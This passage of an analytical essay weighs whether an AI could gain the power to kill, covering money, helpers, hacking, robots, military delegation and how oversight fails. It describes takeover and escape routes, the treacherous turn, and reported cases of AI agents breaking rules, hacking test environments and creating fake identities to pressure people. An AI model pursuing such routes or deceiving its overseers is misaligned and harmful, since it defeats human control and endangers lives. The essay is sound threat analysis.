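An AI needs only the second and third of these to gain the power to kill. It doesn't need to want anyone dead or to outlast its victims. Many of the obstacles RAND found also concern the difficulty of killing the last survivors, which hardly affects whether an AI could kill very many people. A disease that killed 1 percent of humanity would kill about 82 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. The report is therefore good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but very weak evidence that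 an AI couldn't gain the power to kill.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to human survival, argues in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that RAND's bar is too high even for judging extinction. It points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that took control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

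The comparison leaves out the Dutch soldiers who had already died and, more importantly, the German army already in the country. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that plainly could bomb another city. Rotterdam shows that somebody who already has the means to kill may need to use them on very few people, but it doesn't show how an AI would get those means.

The Observatory also complains that RAND's team had no reason to assume a superintelligence would choose from their three routes. One reader replied that even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics ought to name a method the report had missed. The Observatory didn't name one, and it admits that its own account is speculative. Whatever method it used, an AI would probably need some combination of money, helpers, computers, laboratories, robots and factories, and researchers have at least some evidence about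 each.

### Money

An AI could earn money, steal it or persuade someone to hand it over. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on earning. It pairs 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis, with the work a professional produced for each. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared an AI's attempt with the professional's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's attempt as at least equally good.

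In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of the next best models in the comparison. If the projects Claude Fable 5.2 completed were of average value, it would have earned about $60,000 of a possible $144,000. That is too little to buy a factory, but many copies of a model can work for different clients at once, limited only by the supply of computers and the demand for their work.

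The index leaves out physical labour and projects that require dealing with other people, so it is little help in judging whether an AI could run a business. The evidence on that question is less impressive. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. He also says he has tried to automate his own job as a researcher and failed.

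When an AI agent earns money at present, the proceeds go to the person or company that runs it. An AI that wanted to keep the money would need an account it controlled, which usually means finding a person to open one or using a false identity. The Observatory suggests that an AI could instead rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. This would be faster, but the owners would notice the loss and start looking for the money. Money is probably the easiest resource on the list for a superintelligence to get and the least likely to stop it, but most of what it would want to buy still comes from people who can refuse to sell.

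### Human helpers

RAND's report says that an AI would need either people or generally capable robots to do its physical work. Since such robots barely exist, it would have to rely on people at first. The quiz experiment showed that models can already persuade people to believe things that cost them money. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* reports that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model created fake online identities to pressure the people who ran a software project into approving malicious changes.

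Such an attempt falls far short of recruiting someone to help with a weapon, but an AI could hide its purpose by offering people ordinary paid work.

Every extra helper makes the secret harder to keep, though. Suppose each one has a 2 percent chance of becoming suspicious and telling somebody. With five helpers, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent, and with 50 it is about 64 percent. A superintelligence might reduce these odds by choosing its helpers well, and one report might not be enough for anyone to act on. But a plan that needs a large workforce, such as producing gas on the scale that RAND describes, would be much harder to hide than one that needs a few people.

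### Computer systems

AI has advanced furthest in breaking into computers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, had reached the level it calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

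Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them. OpenAI says that Astra can do this "with the right tools and access", so the result shows what the model can do once somebody connects it to a target.

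OpenAI set up tests based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so Astra might behave differently elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that a model can become better at hacking without becoming more likely to hack without permission.

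AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that computers use to keep messages secret and to check who sent them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed method of signing digital messages and on a simplified version of a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

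The two companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards that the US government wants everyone to adopt. They plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They told the government first and haven't said which methods are weak, so outsiders can't tell what an attacker could do with the discovery. In the worst case, a flaw like this could let an AI forge an order that a machine would accept as coming from its owner, without having to break into anything.

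Researchers found these weaknesses while examining the models, and could warn people. An AI working for itself would have no reason to report what it found. But Anthropic and OpenAI point out that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and defenders can use the same models. So better hacking doesn't automatically favour a rogue AI.

Computer access comes closest to the power to kill where software already runs something people need to stay alive, such as a hospital or a power grid. An AI that could shut down many of these at once, and keep them down, might kill a great many people without using a weapon. Hacking alone cannot open a purely mechanical lock, however, and people still determine whether equipment is connected to a network and whether staff can run it by hand when the software fails.

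### Laboratories and robots

Anthropic considers its best model's knowledge of biology dangerous enough to restrict, so it offers the model under two names. Claude Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations that do research in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos. But somebody still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, which a language model can't do by writing. RAND lists these physical steps among the main obstacles to an AI trying to start a pandemic.

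How hard it would be for an AI to make a new pathogen depends on who helps it. The Observatory quotes RAND's team as calling it plausible that various human groups will be able to attack with a new pathogen in the future. If people could do this for their own reasons, an AI might be able to get people to do it unknowingly. But laboratories have managers, safety officers and suppliers who can ask questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor want suppliers to ask more questions. An AI would have much less trouble if its creators had already put it in charge of an automated laboratory.

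Robots could replace the helpers, but today's robots aren't capable enough. Binder reports that they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He argues that the machinery has long been good enough and lacked only something to control it. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have since used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. On this view, an AI that could do any job a person can do at a computer could also operate such machines.

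That seems right for a superintelligence, which could probably learn to control almost any machine, but it would still need the machines. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, so the price isn't prohibitive, but there are few robots that can work by themselves, and their owners can switch them off. For now, an AI could get far more physical work done by paying people.

### The maintenance problem

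An AI still depends on people for electricity, chips and spare parts. RAND's team considered an AI that released a deadly pathogen and concluded that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI relied on "would almost certainly shut down".

This gives an AI that wants to survive a strong reason to keep at least some people alive and working. That reason wouldn't deter an AI with no interest in surviving. Several of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ended their own runs to help the others, so nobody can assume every AI would put its own survival first. Even an AI that didn't would find it difficult to cause human extinction, because it would have to keep running long enough to find the last survivors.

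An AI's need for people to supply its electricity and chips is much less of an obstacle to killing many people than to killing everyone. Tens of millions of people died in the Second World War, and the world still kept its power stations running. An AI could threaten or attack one region while another supplied it with electricity and chips.

### How long would an AI need people?

Automated industry could end this dependence. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, describe an "industrial explosion" in which machines build more machines at an accelerating rate. Their paper, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divides it into three phases. First, AIs direct human workers. Next, automated factories reproduce themselves without human labour. Finally, machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss an argument that the economy could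 eventually double in size every week.

The AI would need people more than ever in the first phase, because they would do all the work it couldn't. It would stop needing them only in the second phase. The third phase depends on technology nobody has built, so the estimates for ordinary factories are a better guide to when the AI might stop needing people.

Binder calculates how fast ordinary factories could reproduce themselves. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminium and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. Today, building twice as many factories would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. If robots did the work, and other robots built those robots, the economy could put nearly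 all its output into growing.

| Binder's scenario | Time to double |
|---|---|
| A fully automated economy that reinvests everything | About a year |
| The same economy, allowing for construction delays | Well under two years |
| One that reinvests only half its output | 20 months |
| One that uses no fossil fuels | Closer to two years |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | About four years, then another two |

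The last row matters most for the maintenance problem, because the first AI able to do all this would start in today's economy. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from there. The machine tools for building robots are scarce, and companies would compete for them. He thinks factories might hire more people during the early boom. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

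His calculation is about growth, though, and an AI's economy can grow fast long before it can run without people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. Throughout that time, people could stop production by refusing to do the remaining task. If that task were maintaining the machines that make advanced chips, a 95 percent automated economy would leave the AI almost as dependent on people as it is now.

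On the other hand, an AI could do without people before it had replaced the whole economy. It could ignore restaurants, schools and most of what people buy, and concentrate on power, chips and robots. It might also stockpile enough chips and spare parts to keep itself running while its robots learned to make more. Binder deliberately assumes that nobody invents anything new, but a superintelligence would presumably find better ways to build things.

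These considerations suggest that a superintelligence would depend on people for several years if it had to use something like current technology. It might depend on them for much less time if it could invent ways around the slowest steps, but this is speculative. The estimate of several years assumes that people want the robots and help to build them. An AI that had to build its industry in secret would take far longer.

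### Could an AI out-arm a state?

Another objection is that armies would stop a rogue AI. The United States has thousands of aircraft and nuclear warheads, whereas an AI starts with none. Even fast growth would leave it vulnerable for years. Suppose it secretly controlled a thousandth of a country's industry and doubled that every year, while the rest of the economy stood still. It would need ten years to match the rest of the economy, and for most of that time the army could destroy its factories within hours.

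This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could win an open war soon after it escaped. But killing power doesn't require military superiority. A country with ten nuclear weapons can kill millions of people even though a stronger country could destroy it the next day. An army also can't do much against a disease that has already spread, and it can't bomb an AI without knowing which computers the AI is using.

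Even drastic measures might not stop an AI that had escaped control. Vermeer has also assessed such measures, including exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere so that the pulse damages electronics. He found that nobody can be confident this would work, since some equipment is shielded, and that it would wreck infrastructure people need and might start a nuclear war. Another option, shutting down the internet, would be extremely difficult.

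An AI might instead try to get states to fight one another. The Observatory notes that RAND's extinction report treats two of its nuclear routes, deceiving officials and taking unauthorised control, as serious risks, though it concludes that neither would probably kill everyone. Other RAND researchers studied how AI could cause a major war and concluded that it probably wouldn't do so directly. They argue that leaders usually try to calm a crisis, and that nuclear deterrence and human oversight restrain them. This record is encouraging, but the deception in those crises all came from other humans, and leaders have not yet faced a superintelligence that could mislead both sides at once.

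The army and the AI also may not be on opposite sides, as the objection assumes. Binder expects a state with automated industry to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, with fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. If the economy doubles every year after automation, a country that starts two years before a rival will have four times the rival's output, so governments would be under great pressure to automate quickly. An AI in such a country would already be making the weapons, so it wouldn't need to out-arm the military.

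## Whether creators would hand over dangerous power

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on people deciding what an AI can access. But people could keep making those decisions until a disaster happened, if they kept choosing to give the AI more access. For example, an AI that already ran a country's arms factories would not need to steal weapons.

### Handing over the keys

*Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 MIRI essay that gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, argues that an AI won't have to seize vital systems such as the power grid. It predicts that people "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically," because AI makes so many things cheaper, faster and more reliable. In 2016, for example, AI let Google cool its servers with 40 percent less energy. A saving like that soon becomes the standard everyone expects, and most organisations switch models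 when a better one comes out. The first AI able to threaten humanity would almost by definition be the best available, so people would probably already be using it to run much of the economy.

That last step leaves out the testing that AI companies usually do before selling their strongest models. Because of this testing, the first dangerous system might spend some time inside a single company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A company that noticed the danger during testing could keep the model from customers, but its own computers would already be exposed.

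The essay compares two investment firms with equally good trading AIs to show how competition discourages caution. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs trade better than people, the second firm makes much more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

An example with invented numbers shows when this holds. Suppose each trade earns a dollar on average, and the careful firm makes 100 trades a day while the careless one makes 1,000. Carelessness brings in an extra $900 a day. If it also leads to one terrible mistake every 1,000 days, caution pays only if the mistake costs more than $900,000, or about two and a half years of the careless firm's income. But a firm can't lose more than it owns. If a mistake did billions of dollars of damage to other people, the firm would go bankrupt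 and its victims would bear the rest, so competition gives firms far too little reason to avoid the worst mistakes.

Real trading firms mostly let software trade much faster than anyone could check, but set automatic limits on what it can buy or lose. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm nearly collapsed, but the industry kept using trading software, with better limits. This supports the sceptics' hope that people can delegate decisions without giving up control. However, people design such limits around the mistakes they expect, and a limit on losses wouldn't stop an AI that made money and planned to misuse it.

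### Taking power back

People who hand over too much power to AI might still be able to take it back, but the MIRI essay calls this a fantasy, because switching off something that everyone relies on requires more agreement than governments can usually get. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. Similarly, if AI helped a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it would mean letting 100 more people die every week.

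Governments sometimes take a valuable machine out of use quickly. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash. The two crashes had killed 346 people. American regulators kept the plane grounded for about 20 months, at enormous cost to Boeing. But the decision was easier because airlines had other aircraft and nobody could deny the crashes.

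The US military's experience with Claude, Anthropic's model, is a more direct test. Claude was the first frontier model to run on classified government networks. In February 2026, the Pentagon decided to stop using it after a dispute over safeguards. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon banned its contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work elsewhere by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

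So a determined customer can remove an AI it relies on, though it took the Pentagon most of a year. The Pentagon also moved the work to other AI models rather than back to people. Switching models would work well if Claude alone were dangerous, but poorly if every advanced model had the same fault.

### When people are no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need humans. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, people would keep their votes and legal rights, but the powerful would have much less reason to respect their interests. Some governments funded by oil already have less reason to listen to their citizens,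 since they can pay their police without heavy taxes.

Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another. For example, companies that ran without people could use their wealth to win favorable laws, which might make it harder for people to compete. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes an earlier account by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because those deals close faster. A company that kept humans in charge would then lose business even if its products were just as good.

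*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious problem for any version in which the economy or the state collapses, because building better AI requires chip factories, investors and a reliable electricity supply. It matters less if institutions keep functioning well but no longer serve most people.

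Another problem is that the power people lose might go to other people. The owners of the automated companies, or the officials who command the automated police, could end up with far more power than anyone has now. AI systems would hold that power only if the owners and officials could no longer direct them. That is more likely if the AIs have goals of their own, so gradual disempowerment makes a takeover easier but doesn't give the AIs a motive for one. An AI that ran a country's farms and water supply could kill millions of people by stopping, if its people had forgotten how to run them.

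### Autonomous weapons

Armed forces could give an AI the means to kill more directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. The main rules, in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

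According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), somebody has to assess the surroundings, decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, and determine that its use will be careful and lawful. The weapon can then operate by itself, without a person approving each attack.

The rules may also focus on the wrong machine. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. An officer might approve every strike but see only the targets the software displayed. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed it used such tools and that humans made the final decisions. The protection this gives depends on whether those people had the time and information to disagree.

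In June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Senators responded that month with bills such as the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for these weapons. A Senate panel has since approved some rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but a panel can't make law by itself. At United Nations talks in Geneva in March, several countries wanted a binding requirement for human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, while others opposed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*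 (2026).

Meanwhile the Pentagon is moving fast. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that calls for the command to be ready to begin operations by October 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption comes from hospitals and factories. Armies can also be slow to change, but they worry less about lawsuits than about falling behind an enemy.

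Drones with narrow software don't give a superintelligence any power by themselves. The danger is that an army would decide a superintelligence was the best available commander for them. If the army let it choose the targets, even for good reasons, it would have the power to kill from the first day.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia wasn't part of either statement. Congress then passed a defence law that makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human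 action. The law is harder to undo than a presidential promise, but it is a statement of policy and gives other countries no way to check whether the US is following it.

Keeping a human in charge of the decision offers less protection if a machine supplies the facts. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive him would have known to report hundreds. The 2022 promise covers the information leaders rely on as well as the final order, so it is stronger in this respect than the one Biden and Xi made.

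### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that withholds a dangerous use of its AI can come under government pressure to allow it, as the dispute over Claude shows. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the military's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that attack without human intervention. On February 27, Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

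Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority thought the designation reasonable and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, with the support of 17 former national security officials. As of November 20, the court hadn't decided whether to do so (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

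Anthropic did roughly what the sceptics hope companies will do, and its most powerful customer punished it. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its competitors could reasonably conclude that refusing the military is very expensive. But Anthropic held to its position for most of a year, and a court agreed that the government had treated it unlawfully, so it is possible for a company to resist the pressure to give in.

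The Pentagon wanted to control the weapons itself, rather than have nobody control them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This is a reasonable principle in a democracy, where voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But a company may know more than its customer about what its model might do. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed. The ban protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind during a battle. If engineers discovered that a model had hidden goals, however, they would have to persuade the military to switch it off.

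### Whose wishes count?

A superintelligence that obeyed people perfectly could still be extremely dangerous, depending on whom it obeyed. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligning an AI may replace one danger with another, because whoever controls an aligned AI could use it to disempower everyone else, and "no human can be trusted with that amount of power". They think this dilemma may be escapable, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

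Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the help of soldiers or officials, who can refuse. A head of state or company could replace them with AIs loyal to him personally. An insider could also secretly train a model to serve him, and it might keep serving him after the government deployed it in the army. A small group might even succeed with only sole access to an AI much better than anyone else's.

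Most of these cases do not bear on whether an AI would gain power against its creators' wishes, because a human supplied the aim.

| Case | Whose aim is it? | Whose wishes does it violate? |
|---|---|---|
| An army uses a model for attacks that its maker forbids | The army's | The maker's |
| An engineer secretly trains a model to help him seize power | The engineer's | The company's and the government's |
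| A military AI deliberately attacks people whom no commander would have approved as targets | The AI's | Everyone's |
| An AI that runs a power grid blocks attempts to remove it | The AI's | Everyone's |

But the engineer's model might help him only until it could act without him, and by then it would control the army. Any plan to replace people who might refuse an order with machines that would obey it also removes people who might have refused to help a misaligned AI.

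One remedy is to train models to refuse unlawful orders, as good soldiers do. But a model that sometimes disobeys is harder for the people in charge to control, and they have to trust it to judge which orders are unlawful. Creators who disagree about whom an AI should obey may also disagree about when it should refuse.

### What AI leaders say they want

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies disagreed publicly about how much decision-making power to give AI. Axios' *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand such power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. The story also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

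Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story, and Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

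Amodei's distinction makes sense for one car, but a single model that drove most of a country's cars would have the power to kill a great many people without governing anybody. The same is true of a model that ran hospitals or water systems. Companies could approve each of these uses as an ordinary task without ever feeling that they were handing over power.

A few days later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Under their proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to work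 with them but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may encourage models to seek high scores by any means.

The proposal would limit an AI's capabilities, however they are measured, but it wouldn't restrict what people connect the AI to. An AI below the limit could still end up running an army. Nearly every company able to build such systems would also have to join the agreement, because those outside it could win customers by exceeding the limit.

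The statements are good evidence that these leaders don't want to lose control, or at least don't want to be seen losing it. We can't infer from them what the leaders will do when a competitor is ahead, or what their customers will ask for.

### When a grant stops being a grant

Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply, and the AI does it very well. The AI has the power to kill from the start, but the city agreed to that, and engineers can still run the pumps by hand. Two later changes could make this arrangement dangerous, even if the AI gains no new access.

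The AI's goals could come to conflict with the city's, or could have conflicted all along. The AI would then already hold its power against the city's wishes, because the city would take that power back if it knew about the conflict. Another possibility is that the engineers retire and nobody replaces them. If the AI is still loyal, the city depends on it but nobody is threatening the city yet. If the AI isn't loyal, the city may find out only when it tries to take the power back.

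Competition makes losing the engineers quite likely, because paying people to practise a job that a machine does better looks wasteful, but competition doesn't make the AI disloyal. The pressure to delegate is therefore a strong reason to expect that some AI will be given the power to kill, but a much weaker reason to expect that it will hold that power against its creators' wishes.

A city whose AI runs its pumps can test how dependent it has become by having engineers run them for one day each year, as long as it still employs engineers. This test doesn't require knowing the AI's goals.

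## Whether people would notice an attempt and stop it

Engineers who can still run a city's pumps by hand are only useful if somebody realises in time that the AI is working against the city. How good oversight has to be depends on which view of AI is right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people mostly need to catch clumsy attempts to get around existing limits, and a few mistakes are tolerable. On the incentive view, oversight has to stop enough attempts that the AI doesn't think trying is worth the risk. MIRI thinks people would have to outwit a superintelligence that was hiding its intentions, so it wants them to stop before they build one.

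### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. To do that, people must sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then look again. It helps to split deciding into interpreting and choosing, because people can misread what they see, or understand it and still do nothing. The paper gives examples of failure at each step, mostly from accidents that had little to do with AI.

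| What people or machines must do | A case where they failed |
|---|---|
| Notice | Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the pilots lost control of the plane |
| Understand | In 2018 an Uber test car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but didn't recognise her as a pedestrian |
| Decide to act | Engineers warned that cold could make the space shuttle Challenger's seals fail, and NASA's managers launched it anyway |
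| Be able to act | In 2014 a hijacked airliner reached Switzerland outside the Swiss air force's office hours, so French and Italian jets had to respond |

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how similar failures could occur in systems that contain AI. It uses a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a loss of control, even if no part has broken. People might misunderstand an AI because their tests can't distinguish the intended goal from a similar one, or because they underestimate what it can do. They might see the danger but refuse to switch the AI off because their income or a vital service depends on it. They might also relax their rules after a few years without accidents, believing this proves the rules were unnecessary.

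People stop an attempt only if every stage of oversight works, just as an AI needs all four of its links to hold. If each of four stages works 90 percent of the time, people stop only 66 percent of attempts. But an attempt may take several steps, and people might catch any of them. If it took five steps, and people had an independent 66 percent chance of stopping the AI at each, the AI would get through less than 1 percent of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since whatever hid the first step would probably help to hide the second.

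Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help either. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly written. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

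Barrett and colleagues point out that people already control things that know more than they do. A chief executive can direct thousands of people whose combined knowledge far exceeds his own. But he can rely on some of them to report the others, and none of them thinks much faster than he does. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their framework would apply to a superintelligence.

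### The continuity hypothesis

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated whether people would get enough warning of a dangerous AI. Narayanan argued for the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will appear first in weak and clumsy forms, so society will have time to respond.

He expects this partly because he thinks AI progress is gradual by default, and partly because researchers can make it more gradual by measuring the right things. He also argues that without continuity, policymakers would be in a very bad position. Demanding burdensome precautions against a danger with no visible signs would be like preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. This gives policymakers a good reason to want the hypothesis to be true, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

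Narayanan thinks small failures can even be useful. If weak AIs escape, people can develop defences that improve as the AIs do, much as an immune system learns from mild infections. But if safeguards prevent every small escape, the first one might involve a very powerful system. He therefore thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and shouldn't rely on that being difficult. This is in slight tension with his later call for companies to control their agents better, though people can both try to prevent escapes and prepare for them.

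If he is right, there should be a series of embarrassing incidents over the next few years, each a little worse than the last, with defences improving in between. A disaster that killed thousands of people with no smaller incident of the same kind before it would be strong evidence against his hypothesis.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the events of 2026 support the view that people would notice an attempt and stop it, because the agents were still far from causing serious harm when people found out about them, and were bad at hiding their tracks. Narayanan had earlier told Cotra that if better AI began to favour attackers over defenders in cybersecurity, people should perhaps consider "where to apply the brakes". He saw no sign of such a shift then, but 17 months later he and Kapoor considered it plausible.

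### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a danger that might give no such warnings. An AI too weak to defeat people has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, since they would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason and might suddenly turn on them, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. He imagined people seeing accidents become rarer as AIs got smarter, and concluding that smarter AIs are safer.

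A good record is weak evidence if a dangerous AI would have the same record. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI has dangerous goals, and it then passes ten tests that a safe AI would always pass. The table shows what probability they should now give to its having dangerous goals, assuming a dangerous AI's results on the ten tests would be independent.

| Chance that a dangerous AI passes each test | Chance that this AI is dangerous |
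|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the theory of the treacherous turn is right, AI systems should cause fewer incidents and do better on tests over the next few years, then at some point cause a catastrophe. Until then, the world would look much as it would if companies had solved alignment, so critics can reasonably complain that the theory is hard to refute.

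An AI that is only fairly good at deceiving people should sometimes get caught, so people should see failed attempts before a successful one, unless AIs become excellent at deception before they have any reason to use it. Companies also replace their models often, so an AI that waits for a better chance may be replaced before it gets one. This gives it a reason to act early, unless it expects its successors to share its goals. If it acted early, it would probably fail, and its failure would warn everybody else.

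The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules long before they could have resisted their creators, unlike Bostrom's AI, which behaves well until it is strong enough to resist. This shows that some AIs will reveal bad behaviour early, but nobody can use it to estimate how many others are behaving well only for now.

### The first try

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument that doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone. People usually learn to build dangerous things safely by trial and error. They can do this with weak AIs, but the first AI able to take over would be in a new situation, and if it succeeded, nobody could correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, for example, because one piece of software used imperial units.

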